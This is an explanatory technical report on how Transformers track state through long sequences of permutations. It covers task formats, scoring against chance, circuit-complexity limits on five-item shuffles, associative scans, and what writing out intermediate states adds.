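# Long-Horizon State Tracking in Transformers: Permutation Tasks and Compounding Errors

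## The task: following a series of shuffles

State tracking means keeping a correct record of a situation while a series of events changes it. A reader does it to follow who holds which object in a story, and a programmer does it to work out what a variable contains after a hundred lines of code. Transformers, the neural networks behind most current language models, often make mistakes when the series is long. To find out when and why, researchers use a simplified version of the problem, in which the model reads a list of shuffles applied to a few objects in a row and must work out where each object ends up.

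Five cups stand in a row, marked A to E. Someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 3, then those in positions 3 and 5, then those in positions 2 and 4. The row changes from ABCDE to CBADE, then to CBEDA, and finally to CDEBA. Each arrangement is a *state*, the order of the items after all operations so far. A *permutation* is a rearrangement of a fixed set of items, and a *swap* is a permutation that exchanges two of them. *Composing* two permutations means carrying out one and then the other. The result is a single permutation, their *product*, so the three swaps together form one permutation that takes ABCDE directly to CDEBA.

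Mathematicians write S_n for the set of all permutations of n items. Three items have 6 permutations, four have 24, and five have 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120. S_n is a *group*, which means that composing two members always gives another member, one member changes nothing, and every member has an inverse that undoes it. Algebraists call a sequence of group members a word, and the *word problem* on S_n is to compute the product of a word of any length. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, point out that this product carries the same information as the final order of the objects, so computing it is equivalent to finding where each cup ends up. Most studies use S_5 because the problem crosses a threshold in complexity theory at five items.

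### A product worked by hand

Li and colleagues write a permutation of five items as five digits. The first digit is the position the item in position 1 moves to, the second is the position the item in position 2 moves to, and so on. Thus 42315 swaps the items in positions 1 and 4 and leaves the rest in place. Their own example composes 42315 with 12534, and including 21345 makes a product of three permutations.

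| Operation | What moves | State | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | nothing | ABCDE | 12345 |
| 42315 | 1→4, 4→1 | DBCAE | 42315 |
| 12534 | 3→5, 4→3, 5→4 | DBAEC | 32514 |
| 21345 | 1→2, 2→1 | BDAEC | 31524 |

Tracing each item separately gives the last column. Cup A moves from position 1 to 4, then from 4 to 3, and stays there, so the first digit of the final product is 3.

Products here run from left to right, with the earliest operation first, the same order in which a language model reads its input. *Debugging code world models* (Rahmani, 2026) puts the later operation on the left, as many mathematicians do. The two conventions differ only in notation.

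The order of the shuffles matters. If 12534 comes before 42315, and 21345 still comes last, the row passes through ABDEC and EBDAC and ends as BEDAC instead of BDAEC. As long as the order is kept, the shuffles can be grouped in any way without changing the result. In the original order, composing the last two shuffles first gives 21534, and 42315 followed by 21534 is again 31524. This property, called associativity, lets a computer compose separate stretches of a long list at the same time, provided it then combines the results in their original order.

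### What a Transformer does with the list

A Transformer turns each token (a word, piece of a word or single symbol) into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention gives each position a weighted average of information from that position and all earlier ones, using weights computed from the vectors. A small network then processes each position separately. Attention can draw on the first shuffle in the context as directly as on the latest one.

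The number of layers, however, is fixed, so each token receives the same depth of processing no matter how long the list grows. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) starts from this fact. A model with 32 layers has 32 rounds of processing whether it must combine three shuffles or three thousand.

A model can work around this limit by generating text. Each pass through the layers produces probabilities for the next token. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model on the longer text, so the model's output becomes part of its input. A *chain of thought* is a series of intermediate steps that the model writes, and can read back, before it answers. Each token in the chain requires another pass through all the layers, which takes more computation but allows more sequential steps than a single pass does.

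### One problem in four formats

How hard the cup problem is for a model depends a good deal on how the researcher poses it. In the opening example, three swaps turn ABCDE into CDEBA.

In the simplest format, the model reads only the starting assignment and the swaps and must reply CDEBA immediately, so all the tracking has to happen inside its layers. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) describes training in this format on examples with 2 to 10 swaps of five entities, with the correct final assignment as the only label. This label shows whether the answer is wrong, but not at which swap the error occurred.

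A second format attaches the correct state to every position of the input:

| Input | swap 1 and 3 | swap 3 and 5 | swap 2 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | CBADE | CBEDA | CDEBA |

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, chose this format to make learning as easy as possible. The first label shows the result of one operation, the second the result of two, and so on up the list. But the labels only correct the model's predictions during training and never enter its input, so at the third position the model still has to derive CDEBA from the three swaps. The way the input is encoded can also make learning harder. In *Reasoning on the Simplex* (2026), each permutation appears only as its place in an ordered list of all 120. If the count starts at 1, the swap of positions 1 and 3 (32145) becomes number 55, which doesn't show which items move,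 so the model has to learn the group's multiplication table from examples.

The third format asks the model to write the states out after the input. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, uses lines of this kind for four boxes; with five cups they become:

```
Step 1 (swap 1 and 3): 1:C 2:B 3:A 4:D 5:E
Step 2 (swap 3 and 5): 1:C 2:B 3:E 4:D 5:A
Step 3 (swap 2 and 4): 1:C 2:D 3:E 4:B 5:A
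Answer: CDEBA
```

Each line now requires only one swap, applied to the line above. However, an error in step 1 stays in the text, and step 2 builds on it. Xin numbered the boxes and repeated each swap because, in pilot runs with five unlabelled boxes, small models got almost no steps right. Without those aids, the test would have measured how well models follow a format more than how well they track a state.

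The fourth format is a code trace. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, turn the shuffles into a record of an interactive Python session, in which variable assignments alternate with print commands:

```
>>> p1, p2, p3, p4, p5 = "A", "B", "C", "D", "E"
>>> p1, p3 = p3, p1
>>> print(p3)
A
>>> p3, p5 = p5, p3
>>> p2, p4 = p4, p2
>>> print(p5)
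A
```

The printed values are *state reveals*, which show some or all of the current state. Here the first reveal makes the second prediction easier, because once the text shows that p3 holds A, the swap before it no longer matters for finding A. Siems and colleagues print only part of the state, because a full reveal would let the model ignore everything before it. They also vary the spacing between reveals, which changes how many operations the model must track unaided.

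Rahmani's traces look similar but work differently at test time. Rahmani studies a code world model, a language model trained partly on program runs with a complete snapshot of the variables after every command. When this model simulates a program, it generates both the snapshots and the commands between them. The trace is therefore a chain of thought in code form, with an added source of error, because the model can miscopy the next command even when it has the state right.

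### Scoring and chance

A score means little without the rate at which guessing would succeed, and that rate varies enormously with the question.

| What the model must give | Possible answers | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| The whole final state, five items | 120 | 0.83% |
| The whole final state, four items | 24 | 4.2% |
| The item in one of five positions | 5 | 20% |
| A choice among five candidate states | 5 | 20% |
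| The whole state after each of three operations, five items | 1,728,000 | 0.00006% |

Scoring the whole state is much stricter than scoring one item. *PAR* (2026) tests models on single boxes, with a chance level of 20%, but its test with swaps counts a sequence as correct only if the answers for all five boxes are right. A model that answered each box correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get the whole state right in only 59% of sequences. Multiple choice can make whole-state questions easier. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces StateBench, a test set that pairs each problem with one correct and four incorrect final states, so a model can sometimes reject a candidate by checking a single variable.

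Researchers must also decide which states to score. Zhang and colleagues compare three rules. Final-state accuracy counts only the last state, prefix-token accuracy averages over the states after every operation, and whole-sequence accuracy requires every state to be right. A model can get the final state right after getting intermediate ones wrong, and its prefix-token accuracy can stay high if it fails only near the end.

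The average also overstates how well weak models track state, because the early states are easy. A model that got the first two of 32 states right and picked the other 30 at random would score about 7%, more than eight times the chance level for a single state. Zhang and colleagues' models scored 5 to 8% by this measure on arbitrary S5 permutations, while their final-state accuracy stayed near chance.

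Replying that nothing changed is a sensible baseline alongside random guessing. Lee (2026), in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, presents the problem as a story about five people in five rooms, in which numbered lines describe two of them swapping rooms. A document counts as solved only if all five rooms are right. Lee also scores the reply "nobody moved". One of the five documents with 1,000 swaps happens to end with everyone back where they started, so this reply solves it. Across the five documents, the reply places 1.4 people correctly on average, compared with one for a random arrangement. With so few documents, a model that solves one of the five may have done no tracking.

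### Parity

Any permutation can arise from many different series of swaps, but for a given permutation the number of swaps is either always even or always odd. This property is its *parity*. The swap 42315 is odd. The permutation 12534 is even, because it takes two swaps: positions 3 and 4, then positions 4 and 5. With 0 for even and 1 for odd, the parity of a product is the sum of the parities of its factors, modulo 2:

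parity(a₁a₂…a_t) = parity(a₁) + parity(a₂) + … + parity(a_t) (mod 2)

Merrill and colleagues compare a problem of this kind to a single light switch. One can tell whether the light is on just by counting the flips, because their order does not matter.

A model can therefore get the parity right but the state wrong. The worked product BDAEC is even because its three operations are odd, even and odd. Applying the same operations in a different order gives BEDAC, which is also even. A model that counted swaps but ignored their order would find the correct parity in both cases and could not tell the two arrangements apart. Half of the 120 states are even, so knowing the parity only raises the chance of guessing the state from 1 in 120 to 1 in 60.

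Some test sets make parity even easier. Xin's problems always use an even number of swaps (2, 4, 8, 12, 16 or 24), so only 12 of the 24 arrangements of four boxes are possible at the end. Zhang and colleagues include a do-nothing operation among their ten possible swaps, so a sequence's length alone does not determine its parity. Merrill and colleagues avoid the issue by using A5, the group of the 60 even permutations of five items, in which parity carries no information.

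### Why researchers chose permutations

A short program can compute the correct state after any list of shuffles, so scoring needs no human judgement. Researchers can make the list as long as they like without making any single step harder. The task requires no knowledge of the world, and memorizing training examples helps little, since there are more than 10²⁰ sequences of just ten permutations from S5.

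The task matters partly because it resembles problems outside the laboratory, most closely variable assignment in code. The StateBench paper separates assignments that overwrite a variable with a fixed value from those that swap two variables, as in `(x, y) = (y, x)`. The value of x after an overwrite is just the last value written to it, but after a swap it depends on what y held before, which may depend on an earlier swap, and so on back to the start.

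To judge how common such dependence is, the same paper takes the short Python functions of CruxEval, a test of code understanding, and counts the steps at which a change to a variable could alter the output. The functions cluster at very low and very high counts. This suggests that long chains of dependence do occur in ordinary code, though it does not show that permutations cause them. Unlike the cup shuffles, a real program may also branch on a random number or on an outside system, as Siems and colleagues note, and then the text does not show which operation took place.

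Stories can have the same structure. In an example from Merrill and colleagues, Alice, Bob, Carl, Dan and Emma each have a coin, and every coin except Carl's is a dime. Alice and Carl then trade coins. Tracking the coins through repeated trades among the five people is an S5 problem. How hard such a story is depends on how it is worded. Merrill and colleagues note that an earlier test of tracking objects in boxes, by Kim and Schuster, uses a format that lacks the full difficulty of S5.

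Their third equivalent problem is tracking a chess game in which each move is written only as a source square and a target square. They use a black rook on a8 and black queens on b8 to e8 to represent the five items, break each permutation into swaps, and translate each swap into a fixed series of moves that exchanges two of these pieces. Any system that could report the final board for all such games could also determine whether the first item had returned to its place, by checking whether the rook was on a8. The argument depends on the notation, because "a8 to a7" does not identify the piece that moves. Standard chess notation does, which may make tracking easier.

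## What proofs show about a single pass through a Transformer

In one widely studied idealization of the Transformer, a fixed number of layers is enough to track lists of shuffles of any length, without writing out intermediate steps, when the shuffles rearrange three or four items. If a long-standing conjecture holds, no fixed number of layers is enough for five items. These results come from circuit complexity, which classifies problems by the size and depth of the circuits that solve them.

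Two theorems together imply that a Transformer with a fixed number of layers probably cannot compose arbitrarily long sequences of permutations of five items in a single pass. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that such a Transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC0. David Barrington proved in 1989 that composing permutations of five items is among the hardest problems in a class called NC1, which contains TC0 and is probably larger.

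### From layers to circuits

A circuit passes n input bits through logic gates, without loops. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so handling every length requires a family of circuits, one for each n.

TC0 consists of the problems that can be solved by a family of circuits, one for each input length n, whose depth stays the same for all n and whose size grows no faster than some power of n. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and threshold gates, which output 1 if at least k of their inputs are 1, and a gate may read any number of inputs. In NC1 the depth may grow in proportion to log n, but each gate reads at most two inputs. A small circuit of two-input gates can compute a threshold gate in logarithmic depth, so everything in TC0 is also in NC1. Theorists usually also require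 that a simple program can generate the circuit for any n, which prevents anyone from building precomputed answers into the circuits.

A proof that places a Transformer in TC0 has to specify how many bits the model's numbers have. Merrill and Sabharwal assume *logarithmic precision*, meaning c·log n bits for an input of length n and some constant c. Merrill and colleagues explain that a model with a fixed number of bits could not average over a long input. With eight binary places, for example, any weight below 1/512 rounds to zero, so an equal average over 1,000 positions comes out as zero.

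At each position, attention adds up to n weighted vectors. Only these sums draw on the whole input, and Merrill and Sabharwal proved that threshold circuits of constant depth can add n numbers of this precision. Such a circuit can therefore compute one layer, or any fixed number of layers. This also holds for wider layers, as long as the width grows no faster than a fixed power of n, because the circuit then stays within the size that TC0 allows.

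### Why five items are harder than four

Barrington's theorem states that the word problem of every finite non-solvable group is *NC1-complete*, meaning that the problem is in NC1 and constant-depth circuits can translate any other problem in NC1 into it. S5 is one such group. If TC0 circuits could solve its word problem at every length, they could solve everything in NC1, and the two classes would be the same.

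Whether a group is solvable depends on its *commutators*. The commutator of two permutations a and b is the product aba⁻¹b⁻¹, where a⁻¹ undoes a. If the order of a and b doesn't matter, their commutator is the identity, the permutation that changes nothing. A group's commutators and their products form a group within the original, and the same step can be repeated on that group. The original group is solvable if repeating this step eventually leaves only the identity. S3 is solvable because it shrinks to its three rotations and then to the identity. S4 is also solvable, shrinking from 24 members to 12, then 4, then 1. S5 is not solvable because it shrinks to A5, the group of its 60 even permutations, and then stops, since the commutators of A5 produce all of A5. A5 is the smallest group with more than one member for which this happens, which is why researchers work with five items.

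Barrington used commutators to build logic gates out of shuffles. Let a be 23451, which moves every cup one place to the right and the last cup to the front, and let b be 31524. Their inverses, a⁻¹ and b⁻¹, are 51234 and 24153. For two bits x and y, the list of shuffles is a, b, a⁻¹, b⁻¹, with a and a⁻¹ included only if x is 1, and b and b⁻¹ included only if y is 1.

| x | y | Shuffles carried out | Final row |
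|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | ABCDE |
| 1 | 0 | 23451, 51234 | ABCDE |
| 0 | 1 | 31524, 24153 | ABCDE |
| 1 | 1 | 23451, 31524, 51234, 24153 | DCAEB |

The row changes only when both bits are 1, so anyone who can track the cups can compute x AND y. The four shuffles in the last line multiply to 35214, which is a single cycle through all five positions, like a and b. The whole list can therefore replace a in a larger gate after a fixed relabelling of the positions. NOT needs only one extra fixed shuffle, which can merge with a neighbour. A formula with d nested levels of gates becomes a list of at most 4^d shuffles, and if d is c·log₂ n, the list has at most n^(2c) entries. So tracking five cups is as hard as evaluating any circuit of logarithmic depth.

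In S3 the construction fails at the second level. Every commutator in S3 is a rotation, and rotations commute, so a gate whose two inputs both come from other gates always produces the do-nothing permutation. One can still add input bits one at a time by pairing the last gate's rotation with a new swap, but each added bit more than doubles the length of the list, so an AND of 20 bits would take over 1.5 million shuffles.

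Together, the two theorems imply that if TC0 and NC1 differ, no Transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision solves the S5 word problem at every length. Merrill and colleagues note that the same reasoning applies to other problems at least as hard as those in NC1, including evaluating Boolean formulas and deciding whether two points in a graph are connected.

### The conjecture in December 2026

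Whether TC0 and NC1 differ still appeared to be an open question in early December 2026. In November, Lee called the separation the standard conjecture, and *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* made its results conditional on it.

This could change quickly. Aaronson (2026) describes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* how OpenAI and Anthropic now upload proofs of major open problems in complexity theory without announcing them. None of the theoretical computer science titles in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of OpenAI's results as of October 7, mentions TC0 or NC1. In November both companies proved VP ≠ VNP, an analogue of P ≠ NP for circuits that add and multiply. Lance Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that this proof does not provide a technique for separating traditional complexity classes,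 which include TC0 and NC1.

Known lower bounds for ordinary circuits are still modest. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (2026) proves that a specific problem on N bits requires at least on the order of N(log N)^η gates for some η above zero, only slightly more than linear. Separating TC0 from NC1 would require ruling out constant-depth threshold circuits of any polynomial size.

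The conjecture could also be false. Aaronson expects the AI labs to find surprising algorithms as well as lower bounds, and a constant-depth method for S5 would be such an algorithm. It would remove the barrier, but it would not by itself show that Transformers can track five cups, because TC0 is only an upper limit on what they can compute.

### Eight permutations in three rounds

The difficulty disappears if the number of layers can grow slowly with the length of the list. Because composition is associative, a network can compose many pairs of neighbouring stretches in parallel, a method called an *associative scan*. The table shows this method on eight permutations, starting with the three from the earlier worked example.

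| Position | Operation | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42315 | 42315 | 42315 | 42315 |
| 2 | 12534 | 32514 | 32514 | 32514 |
| 3 | 21345 | 21534 | 31524 | 31524 |
| 4 | 32145 | 23145 | 13524 | 13524 |
| 5 | 12543 | 52143 | 25314 | 15324 |
| 6 | 14325 | 14523 | 45123 | 15342 |
| 7 | 23451 | 25431 | 15234 | 21453 |
| 8 | 13245 | 32451 | 35124 | 31452 |

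In round 1, each position takes the entry one row up and composes it with its own. In round 2 it takes the entry two rows up, and in round 3 the entry four rows up. If a position has no such row, its entry is already complete and doesn't change. The entry at position 8 covers two operations after the first round, four after the second and all eight after the third. Its last step composes 13524, the product of the first four operations, with 35124, the product of the last four. The result, 31452, turns ABCDE into BEACD.

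The last column contains the product at every position, so the scan finds all eight states, not just the final one. It performs 17 compositions, compared with seven for a step-by-step calculation, but it finishes in three rounds. A thousand operations take 10 rounds, and a million take 20.

Each round suits a Transformer well, because attention can fetch a permutation from a fixed distance back and the small network that follows can look up the product of two permutations in what is effectively a table of 14,400 pairs. Composing three permutations at a time would take fewer rounds but require a table with 1,728,000 entries, and composing 20 at once would require more than 10⁴¹ entries.

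In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2023), Liu, Ash, Goel and colleagues proved that a Transformer whose depth is proportional to the logarithm of the input length can simulate any finite automaton, a machine that moves among a fixed set of states as it reads its input. Tracking an S5 product is a special case with 120 states. Their construction allows a different network for each length. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal showed that the same weights can work for every length. Their Transformer repeats one block of layers for a number of rounds that grows with the logarithm of the length. The theorems don't establish how many layers a trained model uses for each round, which only experiments can measure.

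### A shortcut for three items

For S3 the number of layers need not grow at all. Every permutation of three cups is a rotation by zero, one or two places, either alone or followed by a swap of the first two positions. A rotation by one place is 231, a rotation by two is 312, and the swap is 213. Of the other two swaps, 132 is a rotation by one followed by 213, and 321 is a rotation by two followed by 213.

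Rotations add up modulo 3, with one complication. A swap reverses the direction of every rotation after it, much as a mirror turns clockwise into anticlockwise. A rotation therefore counts as positive if an even number of swaps came before it and as negative if the number was odd. For five operations, the bookkeeping looks like this:

| Operation | Rotation | Contains the swap 213 | Swaps before it | Counts as |
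|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 | 1 | yes | 0 | +1 |
| 231 | 1 | no | 1 | −1 |
| 321 | 2 | yes | 1 | −2 |
| 213 | 0 | yes | 2 | 0 |
| 312 | 2 | no | 3 | −2 |

The last column adds up to −4, which is 2 modulo 3, and the number of swaps is 3, which is odd. The product is therefore a rotation by two followed by the swap, or 321, so the row ends as CBA. Composing the five permutations one by one gives the same result.

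This method needs the parity of the swaps up to each point and then one sum modulo 3, so it never computes the intermediate states in sequence. Attention can supply the underlying counts, because multiplying an equal average over t positions by t gives a total. Reducing a total modulo 2 or 3 is harder. The StateBench paper gives an eight-layer construction that does this for any prime modulus. It assumes logarithmic precision and *averaging hard attention*, an idealization in which a position attends equally to all positions with the highest score and ignores the rest. One such block for the parity and another for the sum modulo 3 make 16 layers, regardless of the number of operations.

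S4 also breaks down into four counts, each modulo 2 or 3. A5 cannot be broken down this way, because it does not split into a smaller group and a set of corrections that depend on that group. Liu and colleagues proved that constant-depth shortcuts exist whenever the group is solvable, though again the network may differ with sequence length. The StateBench paper extends this result to a single network for all lengths.

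### Four levels of state tracking

Unlike shuffles, many updates cannot be undone. For example, `x = 4` erases the old value of x. To cover both kinds, the StateBench paper uses *monoids*, which are like groups except that their members need not have inverses. Krohn and Rhodes proved in 1965 that every finite monoid can be built from a few basic kinds of parts, somewhat as integers are built from primes. The parts form a cascade in which each part's update can depend on the states of those before it. In the S3 shortcut, the parity comes first and determines the direction in which the count modulo 3 moves.

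The paper defines four levels of difficulty by the parts that a problem requires. Each level includes the ones above it in the table.

| Level | Technical name | Example | New part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write-once | r-trivial | `let x = 4` | a latch that can be set but not reset |
| Overwrite | aperiodic | `x = 4`, later `x = 2` | a memory cell that keeps the last value written |
| Self-increment | soluble (solvable) | `x = x + 5` | a counter modulo a prime |
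| Swap | general finite | `(x, y) = (y, x)` | a group such as A5 |

In a write-once problem, the system never returns to a state it has left. In an overwrite problem, it can return, but repeating the same operation eventually has no further effect. For example, setting x to 4 twice is the same as setting it once. Repeatedly adding 5 modulo 7, however, cycles through the same values forever. Increments have to wrap around because the theory covers only finitely many states.

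"Swap" is a rough label for the highest level, because only swaps among five or more variables belong there. Swaps among four variables generate S4, which is solvable, so they belong one level down. The TC0 argument therefore cannot explain the errors that models make on Xin's four-box problems.

Which levels a Transformer can handle depends on its precision and its type of attention. Ordinary Transformers use softmax attention, which gives every position at least a little weight. Some proofs assume *mixed precision*, with a fixed number of bits everywhere except inside the attention sums. The StateBench paper combines earlier theorems with its own to place four variants:

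| Attention | Precision | Problems it can solve at every length |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | fixed | write-once only |
| Softmax | mixed | some overwrite problems, but not all |
| Softmax | logarithmic | at most self-increment, if TC0 and NC1 differ; exact reach unknown |
| Averaging hard | logarithmic | all up to self-increment, and no more if TC0 and NC1 differ |

The lowest two levels show most clearly why precision matters. To read a latch, attention only has to detect whether a certain symbol has occurred, but to read a memory cell, it has to find the latest write. In a long text this means telling position 4,999 from position 5,000, and a fixed number of bits eventually cannot represent the difference. Logarithmic precision can represent it, and averaging hard attention then needs a single layer to read the memory cell.

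Placing fixed-precision softmax attention on the write-once level assumes a particular kind of rounding, and even the order of addition can matter. According to results by Nowak and colleagues, cited in the StateBench paper, a model that adds numbers from left to right in ordinary floating-point arithmetic can also solve some overwrite problems. In those results, no version of fixed-precision softmax attention goes beyond the overwrite level.

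None of the four variants can solve problems at the swap level, though for the two with logarithmic precision this result depends on the conjecture. Softmax attention with fixed or mixed precision can solve only overwrite problems. Repeating a single swap alternates forever between two states, which is not an overwrite problem, so these models cannot solve S5, or even parity, at every length, whether or not the conjecture holds. Real models use a fixed number of bits, often 16, so this unconditional result arguably describes them better. However, it applies only to inputs long enough for rounding to erase information the model needs, and it doesn't give that length for any particular model.

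The positive results carry over to real models less easily than the upper limits do. An upper limit proved for a powerful idealized model also holds for weaker networks, but the 16-layer construction for S3 requires hard attention and precision that grows with the input.

### What is hard to learn

A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't mean that training finds them. Some theoretical work on learning studies *sensitivity*, the number of input positions at which a change would alter the output. A product of n permutations has sensitivity n, because permutations are invertible and replacing any one of them with a different one always changes the result. When the input is a series of overwrites to one variable, the sensitivity is 1, because only the last write affects the output.

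Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, proved that Transformers whose output depends on many positions of a long input sit at isolated points in the space of possible weights. Small changes to the weights destroy the solution, so training tends towards functions of low sensitivity. An equal average over 1,000 positions gives an intuition for this, because changing one symbol moves the result by at most about a thousandth of its range. To compute parity, later layers have to turn that difference into the opposite answer, whichever of the 1,000 positions changed.

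The StateBench paper cites a theorem by Amiri and colleagues that sensitivity grows more slowly than n for overwrite problems and in proportion to n for problems that involve a repeating cycle. Sensitivity thus separates overwrites from increments, while the TC0 conjecture from circuit complexity separates increments from swaps among five variables. Parity and S3 fall between these two dividing lines, because constant depth is enough to compute them but they should be hard to learn. Sensitivity is therefore the better explanation if a Transformer fails on both S3 and S5, while the lack of sequential depth is the better explanation if it masters S3 over long lists and fails only on S5.

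The count of influential steps that the StateBench paper applies to CruxEval directly measures sensitivity. Among the paper's own problems, average sensitivity was low for write-once and overwrite problems and much higher for increment and swap problems. Swap problems with higher sensitivity were harder even for models that had learned the task at the lengths seen in training. This fits Hahn and Rofin's theory but is weak evidence for it, because a problem with more steps that matter also has more operations to track. Presenting the training problems in order of increasing sensitivity made almost no difference. Only Transformers with rotary position embeddings, a common way of encoding each token's position, improved slightly, and only on swap problems of lengths seen in training.

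Length generalization may be even more limited. Theorists often use C-RASP, a small formal language whose operations imitate attention, to describe the problems on which trained Transformers should generalize to greater lengths. C-RASP has the same power as softmax attention with mixed precision, so it does not cover even all overwrite problems. The theory therefore would not lead us to expect a Transformer to learn S5 on short lists and then apply it correctly to much longer ones. But the link between C-RASP and what training finds is a hypothesis, unlike the proofs about which weights exist.

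### Errors at a particular length

Merrill and colleagues qualify their conclusion with the words "at least in the worst case", which might suggest that only a few contrived lists are hard. For S5, random lists are just as hard. Take any list a₁, a₂, …, aₙ, draw n random permutations r₁, …, rₙ, and replace the list with

a₁r₁, r₁⁻¹a₂r₂, r₂⁻¹a₃r₃, …, rₙ₋₁⁻¹aₙrₙ.

Every entry of the new list is uniformly random and independent of the others. But the r's cancel in the middle, so the new list's product is the original product followed by rₙ, which is easy to undo. A Transformer that was right on 60% of random lists at every length could therefore solve any particular list by majority vote over many randomized copies of it, and constant-depth threshold circuits could do both the randomizing and the voting. So if TC0 and NC1 differ, even 60% accuracy at every length is impossible. This step assumes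 a stronger but common form of the conjecture that they differ, which also covers circuits that no simple program can generate.

These results do not explain why a model makes a particular mistake at length 20. A scan over 20 permutations takes five rounds, and a model with 32 layers could use six layers for each. If such a model fails, it may not have learned the scan, it may have misread the input, or it may be using its layers for other computations, but the theorem does not show that it lacks the depth. Lee likewise notes that the asymptotic bound does not establish the cause of errors on finite inputs. Perfect scores on lists of 1,000 permutations would not contradict the theorem either, since ten rounds are enough for them.

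The proofs describe how a fixed network behaves as the list grows. If the conjecture holds, every such network keeps failing at some lengths, no matter how long the lists get, but a deeper network can handle longer lists before it first fails. With a scan, each additional round doubles the length the network can handle. This applies to a single pass, and a chain of thought adds another pass for every token written.

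## What proofs show about writing out intermediate states

A Transformer with a fixed number of layers probably cannot compose arbitrarily long sequences of five-item shuffles in a single pass. It can if it writes down the state after each shuffle, because the number of operations it performs in sequence then grows with the length of the text.

The reason is that information only moves up through the network's layers. Layer 5 can use what layer 4 computed at earlier positions, but nothing from layer 5 reaches layer 4 at any position. The exception is a written token, which leaves the top layer and re-enters at the bottom. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to zero.

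### One written state per shuffle

A *regular language* is a set of strings that a finite automaton can recognize. The lists of S5 permutations whose product is the identity form such a language, since a 120-state automaton can track the product. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that for every regular language there is a Transformer with a fixed number of layers that recognizes it in n + 1 written steps, where n is the input length. Their proof assumes logarithmic precision, averaging hard attention and a slightly more flexible form of layer normalization. If TC0 and NC1 differ, writing out a linear number of steps therefore lets such Transformers recognize languages that they couldn't recognize otherwise.

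Li, Liu and colleagues reached a similar result for Transformers with fixed numerical precision. Their Transformer evaluates a circuit, one gate per token. The position encoding specifies the next gate's type and the locations of its two inputs, attention fetches their values, and the feedforward network computes the output. Tracking five cups takes a constant number of gates per shuffle, so the chain's length again grows in proportion to the number of shuffles. Because the position encodings store the circuit, this construction needs a different network for each input length, while Merrill and Sabharwal's works for all lengths.

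Fixed-precision models gain from writing out intermediate states even if the conjecture is false, because they cannot compute S5 products at every length without a chain of thought.

Very short chains add little. Li, Liu and colleagues showed that a logarithmic number of steps leaves a Transformer in TC0, at least if it uses fixed-point numbers. In their argument, if the model writes only log₂ n states for a list of n shuffles, and each state is one of 120, there are 120^(log₂ n) possible chains, or about n^6.9. Because this is a fixed power of n, a constant-depth circuit can try every chain in parallel, check which one the model would have written, and read off its answer.

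Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that some problems can be solved with about n^1.01 steps but not with any number of steps linear in n. S5 isn't one of these problems.

### The three parts of a written step

To write the next state, a model has to find the next operation in the prompt and the last state it wrote, then combine them. In the product worked by hand earlier, a model that has just written DBCAE must find the second shuffle, 12534, and apply it to get DBAEC.

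In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, each state is a single token, so the model doesn't have to search for the last state, which is its current input. It does have to find the next shuffle. At position i of the text, after a prompt of n shuffles, this is the shuffle at position i − n. To locate it, the model attends equally to a start marker and the tokens written so far. The marker has value 1 and the other tokens have value 0, so their average is 1/(i − n). Each prompt position j similarly computes 1/j. Normalization turns these fractions into unit vectors whose dot product is 1 only when i − n equals j, so attention can select the matching shuffle. The feedforward network then looks up the result, as it does in each round of the associative scan.

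Real models usually spread a state over several tokens. In Xin's format, for example, each line lists every box, so the model must also find the right entry in the line above.

Even a perfect chain does not show how the model gets its answer from it. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) constructs a Transformer that writes the n running products in a 60-element group and then repeats the last one 2n + 1 times. It can take the most frequent token as its answer, so it stays correct even if someone scrambles the chain. A second Transformer in the same paper checks the exact order and outputs a fixed symbol if anything is out of place.

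### A one-block model with solvable training dynamics

Forner, Kühn and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought State Tracking in a Solvable Transformer Model*, separated finding an operation from applying it so that they could write equations for how a model learns each. Their task is easier than tracking a whole arrangement, because the state is the position of one item among 32. The model reads a starting position and ten permutations drawn from a set of 32, then writes the item's position after each one. A single attention head learns where to attend, using only positions in the sequence. A logic module holds a 32 × 32 matrix for each permutation and applies a mixture of these matrices set by the attention weights.

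At the start of training, attention is spread evenly, so a tenth of it falls on the right permutation. If A is this share, the overlap of each matrix with its correct permutation grows at a rate proportional to A + (1 − A)/32, and its average overlap with the wrong ones grows at a rate proportional to (1 − A)/32. When A is 0.1, these expressions are about 0.128 and 0.028. The pull on attention is proportional to the difference between the two overlaps, which starts at zero, so the matrices first learn a mixture of permutations. Once the matrices differ enough, attention moves to the right permutation. This brings each matrix closer to its correct permutation, which in turn moves more attention to the right one. The equations closely matched the average of 100 training runs.

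Accuracy on the last position stays near 1 in 32 for much of training and then rises abruptly, because it depends roughly on the accuracy of a single step raised to the power of the number of steps. Longer lists also slow the early stage. Attention starts at 1/L for a list of L permutations, so the difference that guides it builds up more slowly.

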